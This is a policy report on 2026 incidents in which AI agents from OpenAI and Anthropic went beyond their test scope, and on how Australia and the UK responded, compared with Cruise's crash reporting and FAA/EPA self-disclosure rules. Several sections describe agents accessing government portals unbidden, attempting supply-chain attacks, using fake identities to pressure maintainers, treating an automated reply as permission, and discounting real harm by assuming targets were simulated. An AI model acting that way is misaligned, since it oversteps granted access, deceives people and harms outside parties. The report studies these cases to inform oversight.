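OpenAI waited about four weeks after recording the breach to notify the government, which took another nine days to inform its own leaders. The second delay arose partly because OpenAI wrote to an inbox that outside researchers normally use to report flaws, and described its message as concerning a "security vulnerability". OpenAI's own agent had already exploited the flaw, so the message needed a faster and more senior response than an ordinary tip-off.

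OpenAI also had a better opportunity to raise the matter. Altman met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. It is not known whether Altman knew about the breach by then. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra a week before it told Australia, although its security team had recorded the breach three weeks earlier.

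OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the four weeks between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". Checking was reasonable, since several early accounts of the 2026 incidents turned out to be wrong. But the flaw was still present when Services Australia tested for it in September, so anyone else who found it during those weeks could have used it too. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later.

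### The government's first response

Albanese was in New York for the UN General Assembly when he announced the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and said he had expressed Australia's "extreme concern" to Altman. He objected to the delay and to OpenAI's use of a public mailbox. He said that, on the available evidence, the agent had not compromised the wider network. He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach.

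The government set up a taskforce to investigate the incident, review how agencies handle cyber incidents involving AI, and consider whether anyone had committed a crime. The prime minister's department led the rapid review with ASD, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Office of AI, the Australian AI Safety Institute and Services Australia.

The tabled emails and text messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI would publish the news before the government was ready. They had some reason to worry, but the public was not told until five days after the news reached the prime minister's office.

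### What OpenAI told the parliamentary inquiry

A joint select committee of parliament was already examining AI and its effects on Australia. It held a hearing in Sydney on 6 October and questioned OpenAI about the breaches. Altman declined to appear, and the company sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, from the United States. An Australian committee can summon witnesses but has no practical way to compel someone who stays abroad.

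Kwon's opening statement repeated the apology OpenAI had published on 29 September. He said the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). He acknowledged that the company should have told the affected organisations much sooner. He explained that it had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

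The committee also asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. His answer explains the choice of inbox better than the four-week delay. Kwon agreed when a committee member suggested that the government might never have found the breach without OpenAI's email.

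Kwon described the scale of OpenAI's continuing review to the committee. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Details of only a small fraction of those incidents are public. Kwon said OpenAI had found no incidents involving Australian websites beyond those already public, but could still find more.

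OpenAI described several changes it had made or would make:

- It would notify affected organisations immediately, contact more than one part of government, and send regular updates.
- It was reviewing its agents' test runs as far back as November 2025.
- It now monitored models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorised use of the internet.
- It was setting up a taskforce in Australia to study how to manage the risks of more capable AI.

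As evidence of improvement, Kwon said that the previous week OpenAI had alerted the New South Wales government to another intrusion within 48 hours. KBC does not specify whether the 48 hours ran from the intrusion or from its discovery. If they ran from discovery, the example shows faster notification but not necessarily faster detection than in the Medicare breach, which OpenAI took almost two months to detect.

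OpenAI is not known to have answered any of the committee's questions in private. The public also does not appear to know who at the company decided to wait, or when its senior executives learned of the breach. Those two facts would help the committee judge whether the delay came from a slow technical review or a management decision.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that the company's own search of hundreds of millions of transcripts had found no similar breach of an Australian government site.

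### Whether the breach broke Australian law

Australia's Criminal Code prohibits unauthorised access to restricted data. Like the main US hacking statute, it requires proof of intent, so it is hard to apply when a model acts by itself. However, the Code lets a court attribute a state of mind to a company if its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. An investigator could have asked why OpenAI was still running these evaluations in mid-June after its staff had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission in late May.

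Nobody seems to have investigated whether the AI agent broke the law. The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry in writing that it had not started an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The article also states that the agent broke no current law, which goes further than the evidence allows because neither the police nor a court had examined the matter. عرب 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), which relays an Associated Press report, more cautiously describes the legal position as unclear.

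Australia's privacy law requires the organisation holding personal information to report serious breaches of it, but this breach appears to have involved none. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that notification was at their discretion. OpenAI could therefore have said nothing, and it deserves some credit for coming forward.

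### The reforms announced in November

On 10 November Albanese released the rapid review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the most relevant ones:

- Recommendation 3 asks the government to consider mandatory reporting, with a deadline, of AI safety incidents that include "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents".
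- Recommendation 4 asks it to explore ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for developers that disclose them.
- Recommendation 8 asks officials to consider criminal penalties for flagrant breaches of regulation, and a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that does not take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm.

The government also promised a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties and evaluate models independently. It said it would consider requiring developers to secure their models throughout development and use, manage serious risks, report incidents to the government quickly, allow independent evaluation, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with new standards.

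A duty to report misaligned behaviour would cover much more than the harm-based definitions in California's law and the EU's AI Act. The Medicare breach would probably not meet either definition, but it was clearly misaligned behaviour. If the duty also covered development, it would avoid the European dispute over whether the rules apply to testing before release. But agents constantly misbehave in small ways. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and a regulator that received a report on every minor deviation would struggle to find the serious ones. An obvious threshold for reporting would be access to another organisation's systems or non-public data.

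The proposed offence would let prosecutors examine the precautions a model's developer took instead of having to prove what it intended. Courts would still have to decide which precautions were reasonable for systems that even their makers do not fully understand. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued that executives should face criminal liability because the companies are too rich for fines to hurt. Executives would take more notice, but they might be more reluctant to report incidents voluntarily unless the law protected prompt reports.

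The recommendation asks departments only to explore options, although some headlines announced that Australia would create criminal penalties. The prime minister did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws. He had said that national AI standards due by the end of the year would set out how companies must notify the government, but the length of any deadline was still unclear. In late November, Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns* reported that the government still planned to legislate in 2027. For the moment, Australia was therefore relying on OpenAI's promises, including the voluntary deadlines the company had adopted in September.

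Australia does not appear to have restricted its agencies' use of OpenAI's products in response to the breach. Marles argued that the country could not run away from AI and had to engage with the companies to get protections in place. But the government has other leverage over developers that want to build data centres in Australia. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the breach intensified scrutiny of data centre approvals. The government would have much less leverage over a developer that had no business in Australia but whose agents reached Australian websites from abroad.

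### A government that is both victim and overseer

As a victim, Australia had evidence from its own servers, which the European Commission and California lacked when they questioned OpenAI. Services Australia's staff could confirm the flaw, and ASD could look for signs that the agent had gone further. If the government had published these findings, outsiders could have compared them with OpenAI's account.

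The government released the recommendations but withheld the review's report and findings. Security may justify keeping parts of the report secret, but it probably also covers mistakes by the agencies that helped write it. Services Australia had missed the intrusion in June and left OpenAI's email unread for a day and a half, yet it took part in the review of the government's response. A 2024 audit by the Australian National Audit Office had already found the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*. The agency accepted ten recommendations at the time. OpenAI was responsible for what its agent did, but better defences on the portal might have stopped the agent or at least detected it.

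The lack of a police investigation shows the conflict most clearly. The government publicly considered referring the breach to the police and, as the victim, was the natural party to do so, but it seems not to have done it. Ministers may have concluded that a prosecution would fail, but they also wanted OpenAI's cooperation and investment in Australia, and a criminal case might have drawn attention to weaknesses in the government's own systems. A prosecutor or regulator outside the affected departments would have been a better judge of whether to proceed.

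Parliament did some of this work instead. The committee questioned OpenAI in public and obtained the police's answer. Almost 100 pages of messages, released on 23 November after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them, revealed the government's nine-day delay. The planned AI regulator could do this more systematically if it can investigate government agencies as well as developers and publish its findings without a minister's approval.

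## The United Kingdom's response without a frontier AI law

In 2026, Britain had no law that required frontier developers to report incidents or let the government hold back a model, but its testing body, UK AISI, was unusually strong. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that UK AISI had more than a hundred technical experts. Its annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Before GPT-6 Astra's release, UK AISI found that the model would attack targets outside its assigned scope but could not stop the release. UK AISI also had to disclose a serious incident in its own testing.

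### The Information Commissioner's enquiries

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, already had regular supervisory contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. In early August it said it was monitoring the hacking incidents closely, but it had not announced a formal investigation, according to LBC's *UK data watchdog monitors rogue AI agents after multiple hacking incidents*.

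Two months later the ICO confirmed that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI about recent testing and use of AI agents. It was concerned about reports that agents had bypassed protections, communicated through unauthorised channels and reached outside systems such as Hugging Face. It did not name Google, whose Gemini model had entered three companies' systems. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", as Stan (2026) reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. The ICO does not appear to have published its questions or the replies.

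In the same announcement, the ICO said that ten developers had changed their data practices or promised to. Those changes came from earlier supervision of how companies train models and respect people's data rights, so they are not evidence of a penalty or settlement over the summer's incidents. The ICO also opened a six-week call for evidence on agents, which will inform future guidance.

When data protection law applies, the ICO can demand information and impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the law covers only personal data, so the ICO may have no case when an agent steals test answers or source code, even if the theft does a company real damage. For an internal test in the United States, the ICO would also have to connect the use of the data to the developer's British operations or to services the developer offers people in Britain.

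UK AISI's own incident may fit the ICO's remit better than the Hugging Face attack does. An agent in one of the institute's tests researched a software project's maintainers and tried to contact them. Names and contact details are personal data even when anyone can find them online.

### Why the Computer Misuse Act fits poorly

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 is Britain's main hacking statute. According to an analysis on Mondaq, its offences apply to a "person", English law does not treat an AI model as one, and many of the offences require intention. OpenAI is a legal person, so a prosecutor could in principle charge the company, but proving what anyone there intended or knew would be harder.

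A person commits the basic offence by making a computer do something with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. OpenAI's staff wanted their models to attack simulated targets, and nobody is known to have intended an attack on Hugging Face. Another offence covers recklessness about damaging or disrupting a computer, but the accused must still have known that the act was unauthorised. A company that carelessly but honestly believes its test environment is sealed would probably commit neither offence. A company that learned its agents were inside someone else's system and let them continue would face a much greater risk of criminal liability.

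A victim could instead sue for negligence. The victim would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and that this caused foreseeable harm. Mondaq notes that OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack "unprecedented" but also expected such incidents to become more common. Calling the attack unprecedented might help OpenAI defend itself against a claim over the July incident, but its prediction would make it difficult for any developer to argue that a later attack was unforeseeable. Even a successful claim would mainly compensate the victim and would not give the government a say over the model's release.

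### Access by agreement

UK AISI gets models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, so a developer can withhold access without breaking the law. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without giving it to UK AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute has been excluded from pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access.

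Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies to withhold these models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report described in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. If the report is right, a developer willing to cooperate with Britain could still face pressure from its own government not to.

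On 12 October Narayan said that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list all of them, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He was confident that access would continue, but acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

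### UK AISI's own incident

In late July, while OpenAI and Anthropic were still dealing with their own disclosures, some agents in a UK AISI test used their internet access to target real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test, in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. Staff had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access so they could download tools.

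The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 runs between 25 and 28 July. The table gives the counts by model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore went out of scope in about 21% of its runs, compared with about 8% (10 of 122) overall. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Another set of runs could easily produce a different rate.

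In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow. There was no containment failure, and the agents did not try to break into the institute's other systems.

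Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing classifiers. The institute accepted part of this criticism, saying it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. According to OpenAI's account of third-party cyber evaluations, the instructions also named several systems as out of scope but did not explain how agents could use the internet. Some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge by permitted means. Yet agents sometimes went out of scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so the poor instructions can explain only some of the behaviour.

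*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that recreated the exercise in simulation, strengthens that conclusion. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar results.

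UK AISI handled the disclosure fairly well. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. OpenAI says the institute informed it on 3 August, and the incident was public by the next day. The institute had already notified GitHub, where most of the known activity took place.

It then promised several changes to its testing:

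- Staff must actively justify giving agents internet access, and network controls limit what agents can reach.
- Monitoring during a test can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen.
- Additional checks ensure that agents can solve a task by the intended route.

The institute also began auditing past tests and planned an outside review by METR. In a 1 October post on UK AISI's blog, it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the institute ran agents without internet access in its next major cyber test, published in December. A configuration error still gave the models more access to the simulated network than intended. Because the internet was off, the error affected the quality of the measurement but put no outside organisation at risk.

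### The attacks in GPT-6 Astra's tests

Before Astra's release, UK AISI built a simulated test based on what it had learned from previous incidents. It again switched off the cyber classifiers, but this time the agents could not reach any live systems. Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). These were supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

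Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even after reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A clear refusal might have prevented some of those attacks. But when UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on the simulated internet.

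The institute considered the model's awareness of the simulation the main limitation. Astra might have attacked because it believed nobody could be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues give a reason not to dismiss the result on that basis: Mythos 5 had wrongly decided that real people were simulated. They advise treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model suspects it is in one.

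OpenAI reported more favourable results from its own tests, in which it replayed internal programming tasks and Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 and 73 across 54,218 tasks, but adds that Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials. Both sets of results can be right, because most programming tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone, whereas the British test gave Astra a difficult hacking goal and removed the classifiers.

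### When OpenAI and ministers knew

UK AISI published the Astra result on 28 September, 25 days after the release began. Socket's article shows that the system card OpenAI published at launch described the main findings, so OpenAI already had them. The institute had switched off the classifiers that should block this kind of attack, but OpenAI released the model with them on. It is not known whether the institute's result led OpenAI to change anything else.

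The public record does not show when ministers received the result. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro in early September that UK AISI had tested Astra before release, so government officials knew about the test by then. The spokesperson did not describe the findings. If ministers also had the findings, they could have asked OpenAI to wait or warned the public themselves.

On 1 December UK AISI reported that Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). No security team was watching the network, and some protections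 were off, so the test does not show that the models could defeat a well-staffed defence.

De Zoete said the institute had expected the test to last much longer. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, received the findings before he spoke about AI on 30 November. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before publication. The company said UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public model had stricter safeguards.

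### Warnings and proposals for a law

By early August, Narayan had said that Britain could regulate advanced models if voluntary testing no longer protected the public adequately. He did not say how the government would decide when that had happened. The reported American request to withhold models in September was an obvious reason to consider whether it had. In his October speech he promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but did not announce a frontier AI bill.

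On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which includes members of both Houses of Parliament, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. In November the Commons Business and Trade Committee published a report on AI safety. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* that the prime minister had since taken up many of the report's principles.

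Burnham set out those principles before Parliament's Liaison Committee on 30 November. He wanted people to keep control of AI systems, developers to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts to check developers' work, possibly from inside the companies, and AI to be a force for good. UK AISI had just written to him that it believed, though with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

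Byrne asked whether the companies would accept such principles, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered that he was talking to the companies directly and that some people in the industry wanted governments to intervene, but he did not say what would happen to a company that refused the principles.

The government planned to pursue the principles mainly through an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which it hoped the G20 would sign in November 2027. At home, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI and promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the bill would require serious attacks on essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to be reported within 24 hours. If a developer's agent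 broke into a hospital, the hospital would have to report the attack, but the announcement mentions no matching duty for the developer, which may be the only party that knows where the agent came from.

The government had still not announced a frontier AI bill by 4 December. That day OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and others joined King Charles at Buckingham Palace to present ten principles for AI, including prudence at the frontier and honesty by design. The Ditchley Foundation, which helped arrange the discussions, said the principles were not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

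## How older safety regulators treat companies that report themselves

Regulators of cars, aircraft and factories have handled self-reports for much longer than AI authorities have, and they can impose or waive penalties. An incomplete report can lead to a suspension. California suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023, three weeks after a crash. The company had failed to describe the worst part of the crash to officials.

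### The crash and Cruise's account of it

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Engineering consultants hired by Cruise found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which it was designed to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

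Cruise briefed several authorities the next day. More than 100 of its employees already knew about the dragging, according to a review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and later published. The staff at the briefings planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". Internet problems disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud.

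California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives a harsher account. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, wrote that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. It learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, also had to ask Cruise for the video. It sent a request on 5 October and received the video two weeks later. A CPUC official said Cruise had never offered it unprompted.

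Cruise did send the video to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, the day after the crash. But its written report that day left out the dragging, although NHTSA required a description of what happened after the crash. A second report, ten days after the crash, also left it out, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

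Cruise sent NHTSA a video of the dragging, which a company determined to hide it would probably not have done. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to officials, and a fixation on correcting news reports that Cruise's car had caused the accident. However, Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The charge concerned the written record, while Quinn Emanuel concentrated on the briefings, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. But Cruise was paying Quinn Emanuel, so Cruise's admission to prosecutors deserves more weight.

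### Penalties for the crash and for the report

The authorities responded separately to what the car had done and to what Cruise had told them.

| Authority | Response to the crash | Response to Cruise's account |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspended the permits because the cars were unsafe | Gave misrepresentation as a second ground for the suspension |
| CPUC | | $112,500 penalty and a duty to send it collision reports |
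| NHTSA | A safety investigation | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of closer oversight |
| Federal prosecutors | | $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement to defer prosecution |

Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to IMPO's *Cruise to Pay $1.5M Penalty After Failing to Fully Report Crash*.

All the government fines, about $2.1 million in total, were for Cruise's reporting. Cruise paid the pedestrian more than that, $8 million, in a settlement reported by SFist (2024), and losing the permits probably cost it even more. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date for the suspension, which covered both commercial service and driverless testing.

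The DMV's first ground for suspending Cruise's permits was that the car's behaviour after the collision showed it might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved. Cruise's lack of candour was therefore not the only reason for the suspension, though Quinn Emanuel came close to saying it was when it called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". A full account on 3 October would have given the DMV the evidence about the car's behaviour ten days earlier. The DMV might then have trusted Cruise to fix the software while some cars kept running, or it might have suspended the permits sooner.

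The CPUC fined Cruise the legal maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response* reports that Cruise had first offered $75,000. A maximum that low would not deter a large company by itself.

The terms NHTSA imposed were probably more useful than its fine. The consent order required Cruise to meet NHTSA every quarter and report how many cars it was running, how far they had driven and which traffic laws they had broken. Cruise also had to summarise software updates and explain how it measured safety. The European Commission had no such overview when it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents.

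Federal prosecutors gave Cruise some leniency for its candour after the authorities had caught the omission. The company had investigated thoroughly, published the findings, shared some privileged documents and made witnesses available. Prosecutors also took into account that the employees Cruise held responsible no longer worked there. They could revive the charge if Cruise broke the agreement.

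NHTSA could punish the omission fairly easily because its rules specified what a crash report had to contain. A frontier developer that leaves something out of a blog post has usually broken no equivalent rule. NHTSA's system of a quick report followed by a fuller one would also suit AI incidents, where first accounts are often wrong, because the developer would have to report early and correct its account as it learned more.

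### Aviation and environmental rules that reward disclosure

Cruise was legally required to report its crash. Two other US regulators, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), also encourage companies to report violations that officials might never discover. Both offer self-reporting credit, meaning they reduce or waive penalties for a company that reports its own violation.

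The table compares the current terms in FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024) with the Audit Policy of the EPA.

| | FAA | EPA |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | Within 24 hours of detecting the violation | In writing, within 21 days of discovering it |
| Repair | The company must stop the violation at once and agree a lasting fix with the FAA | Usually within 60 days of discovery |
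| Reward | No action against the company | Waiver of 100% or 75% of the part of the penalty based on seriousness |
| Main exclusions | Reckless or intentional violations, and those that cast doubt on the company's qualifications | Repeat violations, serious actual harm, possible imminent and substantial danger, and breaches of an existing order |
| Discovery by others | The company must normally report before the FAA learns of the violation | The company must report before a regulator would probably have found out, including from a third party |

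The FAA programme is open to airlines, repair stations, flight schools and others. After a company first notifies the FAA, an inspector decides whether the disclosure meets the programme's conditions. If the FAA accepts it, the company normally submits a written report within 10 business days, or 30 calendar days if it needs longer to design its fix. The fix must address the root causes and end with the company auditing its own work. The FAA closes the case only once it is satisfied with the result.

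A company takes some risk by reporting a violation to the FAA. If the FAA rejects the report for failing to meet the conditions, it can investigate the violation and use everything in the report as evidence. If it accepts the report, it takes no action and generally protects the records from public release.

The EPA divides a civil penalty into two parts, one for the seriousness of the violation and one for the money the company saved by breaking the law. A company that meets all nine conditions pays nothing for the first part, but the EPA can still collect the second. For example, a factory that saved $200,000 by putting off buying a filter might still have to pay that sum, so it would gain nothing by waiting and reporting itself later.

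To get the full reduction, a company must have found the violation through an audit or a compliance system. A company that finds a violation by chance can still get a 75% reduction. The EPA will also not recommend criminal prosecution if the company meets the relevant conditions.

The EPA originally gave companies 10 days to disclose a violation, which proved too short. Of the first 274 disclosures, 53 were late, and about half of the late ones met every other condition, according to FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*. The agency extended the deadline to 21 days in 2000. The 21 days start when any employee has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred, so a company cannot gain time by keeping the news from its senior managers.

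Both programmes are meant to catch problems early, while the regulator can still forgive them. The FAA ordinarily rejects disclosures associated with an accident or incident, and the EPA excludes violations that caused serious harm. Under comparable rules, Cruise could not have escaped punishment for its crash by reporting the violation behind it.

*Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* notes that the typical violation companies disclosed to the EPA was relatively minor. It cites a comparison of cases from 1994 to 1999 in which reporting and record-keeping failures made up over 90% of disclosed violations. This may be because companies commit far more small violations than large ones, but they may also keep quiet about the large ones because the reward for disclosing them is too small.

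### When it pays to report

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modelled an authority that detects only some hidden violations. Suppose it detects a violation with probability *p* and fines the company *F*. A company that hides a violation then pays *pF* on average. If it cares only about average costs, it gains by reporting whenever the fine for a reported violation is below *pF*.

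If a company that hides a violation has a 20% chance of being caught and fined €15 million, the fixed amount in the EU's rules for model providers, hiding it costs €3 million on average. The company would save €1 million by reporting if the fine for a reported violation were €2 million, but it would stay silent if that fine were €4 million. If the chance of detection rose to 50%, hiding would cost €7.5 million on average, and reporting would be worthwhile even with the €4 million fine. An authority that gets better at finding violations can therefore offer less leniency and still receive reports.

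Kaplow and Shavell showed that a regulator can gain from charging a lower fine to companies that report themselves, without weakening deterrence. If the regulator sets that fine equal to *pF*, the probability of catching a company that hides times the fine it would then face, a company expects to pay the same whether it reports or hides. The regulator no longer has to investigate the companies that report. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known amount instead of risking a much larger fine.

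If investigators examine 20% of violators but miss the violation half the time, the average cost of hiding it falls from €3 million to €1.5 million. Officials investigating an AI developer may miss a violation even when they have the right files, because the evidence can be spread across millions of transcripts.

The model accounts for fines, but a frontier developer may worry more about a delayed release, bad publicity or lawsuits. Suppose an authority waives the whole fine for a company that reports a violation, but the release is delayed at a cost of €10 million whether the company reports the violation or the authority discovers it.

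| Chance of detection | Average fine for hiding | Average fine and delay for hiding | Cost of reporting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | €3 million | €5 million | €10 million | Hide |
| 40% | €6 million | €10 million | €10 million | Equal |
| 60% | €9 million | €15 million | €10 million | Report |

At a 20% chance of detection, even waiving the entire fine doesn't make reporting cheaper than staying silent, because the fine is not the main cost. In this example, reporting would be cheaper only if a cover-up did more than €25 million of extra damage to the company's reputation.

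These figures are invented, and a developer might overestimate how much reporting would harm it. No authority is known to have delayed a model because its developer reported an incident. But other developers could reasonably see the European Commission's reported plans for proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic as a drawback of disclosure.

The model also assumes that the company knows what it did. In 2026 developers often had to search for incidents before they could report them, and a company that expects trouble from a report has less reason to search. The EPA's larger reward for violations found through an audit partly solves this problem.

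### Whether self-reporters behave better afterwards

A regulator that forgives a company usually hopes it will comply better in future. The best-known evidence on whether companies do so comes from the EPA's Audit Policy. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that firms that voluntarily disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted enforcement away from these firms, and the improvement suggests they were right to.

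In an earlier version of the study, Toffel and Short (2008) examined facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. They found that, on average, facilities that joined the EPA programme went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators scrutinised them less.

However, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of fewer toxic releases at facilities that already had clean compliance records, but none at facilities with worse histories. Regulators seem to have recognised the difference, since they gave the first group what the draft calls an "inspection holiday" but did not significantly reduce their scrutiny of the second.

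One explanation is that disclosure helps regulators identify companies that were already well run. A careless company can adopt a voluntary code of conduct as easily as a careful one. Admitting a violation is harder, so regulators can learn more about a company from it. It is less clear how much the programme itself changed companies' behaviour, because they chose whether to join, and those that joined may already have been planning to improve.

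The finding is encouraging for AI regulators but gives them little reason to reduce scrutiny after a single report. There are too few frontier developers for a comparable statistical study, and they do not yet have long compliance records. OpenAI had another containment failure two months after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so pausing inspections after the first disclosure would have been a mistake.

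### How the rules would have applied to the 2026 incidents

The FAA and EPA programmes both work only when there is a violation that the regulator could otherwise punish. In most of the AI incidents of 2026, it was unclear whether the developer had broken any law. A promise to waive penalties gives a company no reason to report if it faces none, so a government would have to define what counts as a violation before a similar programme could work for AI.

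That definition would also have to distinguish a violation from an accident. The unauthorised message board that OpenAI staff noticed in late May was the sort of early problem that a forgiving programme is meant to uncover, while the July attack on Hugging Face was closer to an accident. Under a programme like the FAA's, OpenAI might have earned credit for reporting the message board but not the attack.

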